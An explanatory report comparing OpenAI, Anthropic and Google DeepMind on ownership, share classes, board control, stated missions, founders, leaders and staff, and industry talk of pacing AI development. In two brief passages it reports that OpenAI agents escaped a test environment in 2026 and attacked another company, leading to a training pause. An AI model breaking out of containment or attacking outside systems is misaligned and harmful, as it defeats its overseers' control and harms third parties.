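# OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compared: people, missions, ownership and control

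## Which three developers are being compared, and what does it mean to control one?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Each offers a family of general-purpose models that answer questions, write text and software, and carry out long tasks on a computer. The three compete for the same customers, but Google, which owns Google DeepMind, also owns more than a tenth of Anthropic.

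OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. In a further reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 9 million paying business users and Codex had 1.6 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026).

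Anthropic makes the Claude models. It was founded in 2021, and the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei run it (Fortune, 2026). It first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. This initial public offering (IPO) raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

Google DeepMind makes the Gemini models. Google formed it in 2023 by merging two of its labs, DeepMind and Google Brain, under DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. DeepMind started in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. It became known for AlphaGo, the first program to beat a world champion at the board game Go, and later for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Google Brain started inside Google in 2011 and in 2017 invented the Transformer, the network design that Google DeepMind describes as underpinning almost all large language models.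 Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, a publicly traded holding company, so Alphabet's shareholders ultimately own Google DeepMind.

### Directors and their duties

Managers run a company from day to day, under a chief executive. A board of directors, a small group that oversees them, hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act carefully and loyally for someone else's benefit. The kind of organisation determines who must benefit.

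In an ordinary business corporation such as Alphabet, directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders. They have wide discretion in how they meet it. For example, they can spend heavily on safety if they believe this is good for the company's long-term value.

A nonprofit has no shareholders and may not pay out its surplus as dividends. Its directors have a legal duty to serve its stated purpose, and the state's attorney general can take them to court if they betray it. A nonprofit can own a business, as the OpenAI Foundation does, and this gave public officials a say in OpenAI's affairs that they don't have in most companies. OpenAI says it spent nearly a year in talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware before its 2025 reorganisation. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they owe duties to both a charity and a business.

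OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for its IPO, lists what its directors must balance: stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit specified in its charter, which is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good.

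This binds a board only loosely. The Delaware statute contains no formula for the balance, and an informed director with no personal stake in a decision satisfies it as long as some person of ordinary, sound judgment would have approved the decision. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who advised Anthropic on its structure, write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the form "allows" a board to pursue profit and mission together. "Allows" is accurate because the board has wide discretion. If shareholders sue a PBC's board for holding back a lucrative model that looks dangerous, the board has a good defence, and it would probably also have one if it released the model.

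Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, not customers, neighbours or others whom the company harms. In an unlisted company, the shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. Anthropic's IPO therefore made the threshold much lower. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 shares are now enough, whereas 2% of the company would have cost some $30 billion. OpenAI Group is still unlisted, and 2% of it comes to $25 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation it has been seeking from investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Realistically, only the Foundation and a handful of very large investors could meet that threshold.

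OpenAI has an outside enforcer of another kind, California's attorney general. The OpenAI Foundation signed a memorandum with the attorney general that confirms the Foundation's authority to appoint and remove every director of the business, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. No charity controls Anthropic. It has the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Morley and colleagues name only the company itself and sufficiently large, long-standing groups of stockholders as able to enforce the trust's terms.

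### Shares and votes

A share normally combines an economic right and a voting right. The economic right is a claim on dividends and on the proceeds if the company is sold. The voting right is a say in electing directors and in a few other major matters. A company can separate these rights by issuing share classes with different mixes of the two, so the people who own most of a company may not control it.

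Anthropic has separated economic ownership from control about as far as possible. According to its S-1, members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners hold Class N shares, which have the same economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds Class T stock, which has no economic value but elects a majority of the board. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share, which also has no economic value but carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

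Amazon's 1.94 billion Anthropic shares were worth about $161 billion at the IPO price (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). All of them are Class N shares, so someone who bought a single Class A share for $83 has more votes than Amazon. However, Class N shares generally gain voting power by converting to Class A when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer.

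Alphabet uses a milder version of the same device. Its Class B shares have ten votes each, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of them. They therefore have just over half of the votes while owning a much smaller part of the company's value.

All of OpenAI Group's owners hold the same type of stock, but the Foundation also has special governance rights. When the reorganisation closed, Microsoft owned slightly more of the business than the Foundation did, but only the Foundation could appoint the directors. Sam Altman leads the company as chief executive but reportedly took no equity in the new company, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

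Stock exchanges call a listed company a "controlled company" if one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors or to leave pay and board nominations to independent directors. Anthropic has declared itself a controlled company, so it is eligible for these exemptions.

### The position in December 2026

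| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a PBC, OpenAI Group | PBC | Part of Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, which is an ordinary corporation |
| Stated purpose | To ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | To develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit | To build AI safely and responsibly so that it benefits everyone (a published aim, without a PBC's legal duty behind it) |
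| Largest owners | Microsoft (about 27%) and the OpenAI Foundation (26%) as of October 2025, both probably lower now; SoftBank (about 13%) as of November 2026 | Amazon (14.6%) and Google (13.4%) at the IPO, neither with a vote | Alphabet owns all of it |
| Who appoints the board | The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven directors; shareholders elect three, with the founders holding 50.1% of that vote | Alphabet's shareholders elect Alphabet's board; Page and Brin have just over half of the votes |
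| Who leads | Sam Altman, chief executive | Dario Amodei, chief executive; Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board | Demis Hassabis, chief executive of the unit, under Alphabet's management |
| Publicly traded? | No; a listing is expected in the first half of 2027 | Yes, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026 | Not on its own; Alphabet's shares are |

OpenAI's percentages are the least certain entries. Microsoft's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in June 2026 still put its stake at 27%, worth $135 billion, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP. Those figures date from October 2025, and OpenAI has since been selling new shares, which shrinks everyone else's portion. The February 2026 round brought commitments of $110 billion from Amazon, the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. If OpenAI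 issued all the shares at that price, they would make up 110/840 of the company, or about 13%. Microsoft's 27% would fall to about 23.5% and the Foundation's 26% to about 22.6%.

SoftBank paid its $30 billion in three equal instalments, in April, July and October, and now holds about 13% of OpenAI after investing $64.6 billion in total, according to Sina's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026). The exact ownership split today depends on how much the other investors have paid in.

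This dilution reduces the Foundation's financial interest but not its control, because its power to appoint directors comes from its special rights rather than the size of its stake. At the end of 2025, its equity was worth about $140.2 billion and its rights to further shares another $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

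OpenAI's listing date has also moved. The company filed confidential IPO paperwork in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that in September Altman ruled out a 2026 listing and gave the remaining safety work as a reason.

### Four kinds of power

Controlling an AI developer can mean having the power to appoint its directors, choose its chief executive, decide whether to release a model, or supply and withhold money. Different people can hold each of these powers.

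Lawyers look first at the power to appoint directors, but this power gives only indirect control. Directors owe a duty to the company, not to whoever appointed them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and remove four of Anthropic's directors, but it is not entitled to order them to stop a release. The power to appoint can also be limited. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting Anthropic's founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

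The board chooses the chief executive, at least on paper. OpenAI's board used this power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Employees revolted and investors pressed for a reversal. Four days later Altman was back, and most of the directors behind the dismissal were on their way out, though nobody had shown that the board lacked the legal right to dismiss him. Google DeepMind could not have a comparable contest, because Hassabis runs a unit of Alphabet, whose management can replace him.

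Decisions about releasing models come up often and quickly and depend on technical evidence, so managers tend to make them. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or someone he designates decides, as Stokel-Walker explains. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Anthropic's prospectus is less clear about who makes the final decision. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for managers to defer to the board on such questions.

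Share classes don't show how much financial power other companies have over a developer. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they rent it computing capacity and resell its models. According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic has committed to paying Google at least $121.3 billion up to July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion up to April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic also relies more than it used to on selling through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023 but about 44% between January and September 2026. Anthropic warns investors that these companies may put their own computing needs, or those of its competitors, ahead of Anthropic's. Lina Khan, who opened a federal inquiry into such deals as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that worried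 regulators.

The cloud companies have limited power over Anthropic. At the IPO price, they had a combined paper gain of roughly $260 billion, which is a strong reason not to damage the company, and Anthropic can play its three suppliers off against one another. Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion on hand in the October filing, before the IPO added to it, which makes Anthropic less vulnerable to a funder's threat to walk away.

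OpenAI is more exposed to pressure from investors at the moment. In September it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, so it cut the request to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, without any shareholder vote. On 1 December, EconoTimes described the round as still incomplete.

Alphabet funds Google DeepMind, so Hassabis doesn't have to seek outside investors. But Alphabet can also replace him as the lab's leader or stop a release.

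## Why was each developer founded, and what does it now say it is for?

The founders of all three developers expected AI to match human abilities one day and worried about what would follow, yet they concluded that they should help build it. Hassabis, Altman and Dario Amodei were already competing with one another in May 2023, when they all signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

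### The founding texts

DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general AI, meaning a system that can learn many kinds of task. Its founders said they would first solve intelligence, then use it to solve everything else. In the early years the lab worked mostly on the first step and used games as tests. Google DeepMind says one program, DQN, learned to play 49 Atari games from the pixels on the screen and an instruction to maximise the score. AlphaFold is probably the best example so far of the second step.

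Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, said in a 2011 interview that AI was his number one risk for the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

OpenAI was founded partly in response to DeepMind. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. OpenAI (2015) named no rival in its public announcement that December. It argued that nobody could predict when human-level AI would come within reach, and that when it did, the world would need a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. The founders thought a nonprofit could do this because its researchers would have no financial obligations. They promised to share any patents with the world. Donors committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next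 few years. It badly underestimated the cost, and the need for money is behind most of its later changes in structure.

Since the OpenAI Charter of April 2018, OpenAI has stated its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The Charter adds that OpenAI would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve this.

The Charter's stop-and-assist pledge says that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. It made the pledge because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions.

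The pledge is weaker than it sounds. OpenAI judges whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to qualify, so it can always decide that none does. The pledge also doesn't cover careless rivals, so OpenAI could keep racing if one took the lead, which is when a race would be most dangerous.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. Amodei has since said that his group believed models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power, but that developers also needed to work on making them safe. He has also said that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision and better to pursue your own. This tactful account implies that the group did not trust OpenAI's leaders to do the necessary safety work.

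Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains the reasoning more fully. A major reason for starting the company was the belief that safety researchers need to work on the most capable models, inside an organisation that prioritises safety.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has published the successive wordings of Anthropic's legal purpose. In 2021 it was to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later certificates changed the ending to refer to humanity's long-term benefit, and Anthropic used that version in its October 2026 prospectus. Both versions commit the company to developing AI, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could fulfil its purpose by helping another developer, as OpenAI could in principle fulfil its mission.

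### What each means by AGI

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is a demanding test, since a lot of valuable work is physical.

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for general AI rather than a single threshold. It grades systems against skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. A "competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

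Anthropic mostly avoids the term. *Core views* discusses "transformative AI" and systems that might equal or exceed people at most intellectual tasks. Amodei prefers "powerful AI", by which he means roughly a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks.

The three could therefore agree on what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. This matters for the stop-and-assist pledge because a rival could be close to building a system that outperforms every living scientist, and OpenAI could still say the system was nowhere near doing most economically valuable work.

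Euronews (2026) reported in April on new OpenAI principles that play down AGI. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring.

### The case for building it, and the objection

Anthropic has made the most explicit argument. *Core views* argues that very capable AI will probably arrive soon whatever Anthropic does, because training models with more computing power predictably improves them. Nobody knows how to make such systems reliably behave well. Anthropic compares the problem to chess, where a novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The most serious problems may appear only in models near human level, and some safety methods work only on large models, so a developer that cares about safety has to own large models. Morley and colleagues add that the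 founders believed Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

OpenAI similarly wrote in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocating good policy and safety would not be enough. *Planning for AGI and beyond* added that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. More recently, OpenAI has put more weight on the benefits of AI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, call it "imperative" to keep building smarter AI. They also defend competition, which they say gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

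Google DeepMind argues for its work mainly by citing AI's benefits. It says AI could be one of the most important and beneficial technologies ever invented, and points to advances in science and engineering.

The obvious objection is that each new frontier developer makes the others hurry, leaving everyone less time to solve the safety problems. *Core views* concedes this danger and describes a "difficult trade-off". Anthropic had at first acted on this concern by keeping the first version of Claude, trained in spring 2022, for safety research. It began releasing Claude once the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. But such restraint works only for a developer that is content not to lead. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's 2026 prospectus presents recursive self-improvement, or using AI to build better AI, as the company's core business plan and warns investors that the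 company will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

Some critics think the safety argument is a cover. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a summary of one such critique, which concludes that Anthropic's real mission is to develop advanced AI for commercial and strategic reasons. Motives are hard to establish from outside, but the objection about racing doesn't depend on them, because sincere people could still speed up a race.

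Developers reply that stopping would leave the lead to someone less careful. They also argue that they need stronger AI to make later AI safe. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expressed this view in September, according to Fortune (2026). But he also called racing towards self-improving AI risky and favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, announced his departure that same week and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives.

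The claim that safety researchers need frontier models has held up fairly well. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked another company. Researchers could hardly have discovered that behaviour in a much weaker model, though such a model could not have carried out the attack either.

The argument about less careful rivals is weaker. OpenAI's founders applied it to Google, and Anthropic's founders later applied a version of it to OpenAI. Each decision may have been reasonable on its own, but the result is three frontier developers where there might have been one or two. Whether this made things worse depends on how fast Google would have moved without competition, which nobody can now know.

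### How the wording has changed

US charities describe their mission in an annual tax return, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether they still deserve their tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Mission in OpenAI's filing |
|---|---|
| 2016 | To benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", to help the world build safe AI and to share plans openly |
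| 2018 | Drops the promise of openness |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | OpenAI will itself develop and responsibly deploy safe AI, instead of helping the world to build it |
| 2022 | Adds "safely", so that the aim is AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" |

OpenAI filed the 2024 version in late 2025, around the time of its reorganisation. Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, thinks the deletion signals that OpenAI gives profit a higher priority than safety.

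The removal of "safely" is weaker evidence of a change in OpenAI's views than it looks. The word had been in the filings for only two years, and the new sentence is almost identical to the mission in the 2018 Charter, which did not include "safely" either. The removal of the phrase about financial return is more informative, because OpenAI had become a business that needs to make money for investors.

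Ebrahim's point about accountability is stronger. Under the 2025 agreements with the attorneys general, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions. A sensible director would conclude that unsafe AGI cannot benefit all of humanity. But if a director concluded otherwise, a regulator would find it harder to show that the decision went against the mission, because the mission does not mention safety.

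OpenAI's founding announcement has changed too. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduces a version in which the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", and MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The version now on OpenAI's website, still dated 11 December 2015, omits "safely" and ends the phrase at "as possible". It is unclear when the word disappeared, or whether anyone removed it deliberately.

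The principles that OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the Charter's stop-and-assist pledge, and Euronews concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. The pledge probably still formally applies. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the reorganisation, the 2025 agreements require OpenAI Group to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission.

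The agreements also require OpenAI Group to publish an annual report on its progress towards the mission. The reorganisation closed in late October 2025, so the first report is due, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it as of early December 2026. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm in the report that the pledge still holds and to explain what it has done to prepare for carrying it out.

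Anthropic's descriptions of risk have changed more in tone than in content. In *Core views*, it wrote that if safety turned out to be unsolvable, "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI", and that it would then try to persuade the world's institutions of the danger. It would assume that safety might be unsolvable until it had good evidence to the contrary. Its October 2026 prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The prospectus contains more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including this warning, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*.

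The length proves little, because companies protect themselves from lawsuits by listing every risk they can think of. Mowshowitz found the prospectus too mild because Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary. A company selling shares has an obvious reason to describe its risks mildly.

Of the three developers, only Google DeepMind uses the word "safely" in its current short statement of purpose, though it doesn't name a particular danger there. In 2025, Google removed a more specific commitment, its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

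### Slowing down alone or together

In 2023 Anthropic planned to promise that, whatever its rivals did, it would develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if it could meet safety standards. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts that in 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead". The reasoning was that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would take the lead.

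Anthropic made its new position explicit in a post on 4 June 2026, which Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so in a way it could verify. The systems for verifying this do not exist yet, and Anthropic promised to help build them. Its prospectus is consistent with this position. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but wants any slowdown to apply across the industry.

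Many employees hold the same view. In July 2026 staff at the leading developers published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories on 28 July, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google as a whole. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, and its head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that pacing AI was "in everyone's interest".

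Hassabis similarly said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in.

OpenAI's leaders went further on 30 November, writing that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, than lose human control over the future by building it. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed people, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are sufficient. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

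Leaders of all three developers support slowing down together, but none promises a long slowdown alone. This position is easy to hold because it requires nothing of a developer until the others agree, but it may also be correct. If one developer stopped for a year and the others carried on, the world might gain very little time and lose one of its more careful developers.

But the claim that no developer can slow down alone is too strong. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, "at a real competitive cost", and it is still at the frontier. Altman said the same month that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Taken literally, this would sometimes require OpenAI to slow down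 even if its rivals did not.

Agreeing to slow down together could also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company, SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The suit looks weak on that point, because supporting the same policy in public is very different from agreeing to restrict output. A private deal to hold back models would be much riskier without a waiver or a law permitting it.

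## Who founded and leads each developer, and where do its staff come from?

DeepMind's founders came mostly from academic research, and OpenAI's came from a mixture of start-ups and AI laboratories. Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI.

### The founders

Demis Hassabis was a chess prodigy who joined a games studio as a teenager. After university he founded his own studio, Elixir, to make a political simulation with hundreds of characters, each with its own personality. The computers of the time couldn't run the full game. A cut-down version came out years late, and the studio soon closed. According to millicosm's *Book Review*, a blog post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, programming those characters convinced Hassabis that hand-written rules would never lead to powerful AI. He took a doctorate in neuroscience to study how brains produce intelligence.

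Shane Legg had written his doctoral thesis on how to define and measure machine intelligence, and he popularised the term AGI. He also knew the few people who already took superhuman AI seriously. One of them, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first investor. Mustafa Suleyman, the third founder, had no research training. He had left Oxford without a degree and helped start a telephone helpline for young Muslims. At DeepMind he worked on practical uses of AI, especially in hospitals. Suleyman left Google in 2022 and joined Microsoft two years later. Legg stayed on as chief AGI scientist after DeepMind merged with Google Brain.

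OpenAI named eleven founders in 2015. Sam Altman had dropped out of Stanford to start a location-sharing app and then ran Y Combinator, which invests in startups and coaches their founders. Elon Musk already led Tesla and SpaceX. Greg Brockman had been chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe. Ilya Sutskever was the best-known scientist in the group. As a student of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, he had helped build AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program whose success led much of the field to adopt neural networks. He had then worked at Google Brain. Most of the others were researchers or engineers.

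By August 2024, the only founders still at OpenAI were Altman, Brockman and the researcher Wojciech Zaremba. Musk had left the board in 2018 and later started a rival company. Sutskever left in 2024 to start another.

Anthropic lists seven co-founders, all of whom came from OpenAI. Two of them were not researchers there, although inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude* describes all seven that way. Daniela Amodei studied at the University of California, Santa Cruz, worked at Stripe and became OpenAI's vice-president of safety and policy. Jack Clark was a technology journalist before he ran OpenAI's policy work. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, has a doctorate in physics, as do Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish. Tom Brown was the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time. Chris Olah, who has no degree, helped to create interpretability,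 the study of what happens inside a neural network. Some lists add an eighth co-founder, Ben Mann, who also came from OpenAI.

Anthropic's founders were therefore insiders who had built some of the most important large language models. They have also stayed together much better than OpenAI's founders. According to Anthropic, all seven still jointly hold the founders' special share.

### Present leaders

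Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind in August 2026 (Nolan, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, 2026). He is now the unit's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist (Free Press Journal, *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul*, 2026), and he still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, runs Google DeepMind day to day and is responsible for Gemini. He is a senior vice-president and reports to Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The unit no longer has a chief executive of its own (杨, *DeepMind 重组*, 2026).

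Kavukcuoglu is also a researcher by training. He joined DeepMind in its early years and co-wrote the paper on DQN, the company's program for playing Atari games.

A start-up investor, Altman, and an engineer, Brockman, still hold OpenAI's top two posts. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, rose through its research teams and led the development of GPT-4. Anthropic's chief executive is a scientist, and its president is a manager with a policy background. Anthropic has also hired from government. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, became its first chief global affairs officer in August 2026.

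### Directors and trustees

Few of the people who oversee these managers have worked on AI safety.

| Body | Members and their backgrounds | Who has worked on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation board (members at the October 2025 reorganisation who were still there that December, plus a later appointment) | Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Sam Altman (technology companies); Adebayo Ogunlesi (finance); Paul Nakasone (military and intelligence); Sue Desmond-Hellmann (medicine and philanthropy); Nicole Seligman (law); Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano (research) | Kolter and Christiano |
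| Anthropic board (May 2026) | Dario and Daniela Amodei (AI); Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings (technology companies); Yasmin Razavi (venture capital); Vas Narasimhan (pharmaceuticals); Chris Liddell (corporate finance and the White House) | Dario Amodei as a researcher, Daniela Amodei as a manager |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (October 2026) | Neil Buddy Shah (global health); Richard Fontaine (national security); Ben Bernanke (central banking); Christopher Stubbs (astrophysics) | None |
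| Alphabet board (2025) | Mostly technology executives, investors and university scientists | None |

The names of Anthropic's directors come from an organisation chart in The Information's *OpenAI’s Light Balance Sheet Could Face a Hard Look Before IPO*, and those of its trustees from Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. The last column counts people who have done or managed work on making AI safe. A looser definition would add a few more, such as Nakasone, who ran the US National Security Agency and knows a great deal about protecting computer systems.

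Christiano is the most experienced safety specialist on any of these bodies. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation says he will stay out of all model evaluations and all OpenAI matters at the center. This addresses a conflict of interest, but it also prevents the government from using one of its best-qualified people to test models.

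Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, studies how people can trick AI models into ignoring their safeguards. He chairs the Safety and Security Committee, which Christiano has joined. Both attend OpenAI Group's board meetings as non-voting observers, so their influence depends mainly on the committee.

Anthropic's description of the Long-Term Benefit Trust puts AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise, but no current trustee has made a career in AI safety. The trust did have an AI safety expert early on, when Christiano was a trustee, and OpenAI's Foundation has one now. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

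That description is fair, but it matters less than it may seem because the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and a former chair of the Federal Reserve may do this as well as an alignment researcher could. Stubbs also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, so he is used to judging technical claims outside his own field. But Kahn writes that the trustees also advise Anthropic's leaders on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks. For that advice, they have to rely heavily on what the company's own researchers tell them. One of the five seats was vacant in October, after Cuéllar left the trust to work for the company.

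### Headcounts and locations

Anthropic's staff count is the most reliable because it comes from a securities filing. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) reports, based on the amended S-1, that Anthropic had 5,300 staff in the third quarter of 2026, five times as many as at the end of 2024. The early numbers below come from The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*.

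| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 375 (February) | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | No comparable figure | About 1,060 |
| 2026 | About 4,500 | 5,300 (September) |

OpenAI's 2026 figure is an estimate. Its IPO paperwork is still confidential, and it has probably hired more people since, so it is unclear which of the two is larger today. Press counts can also be far out of date when companies grow this fast. The Information's chart still showed Anthropic with around 3,000 employees in May 2026, four months before the filing's date.

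Most staff at OpenAI and Anthropic joined after late 2023. Even if nobody had left, people who worked at Anthropic then would make up less than 6% of its current workforce, and the equivalent share at OpenAI would be about 17%. Stories about either company's early days therefore describe a workplace that few current employees experienced.

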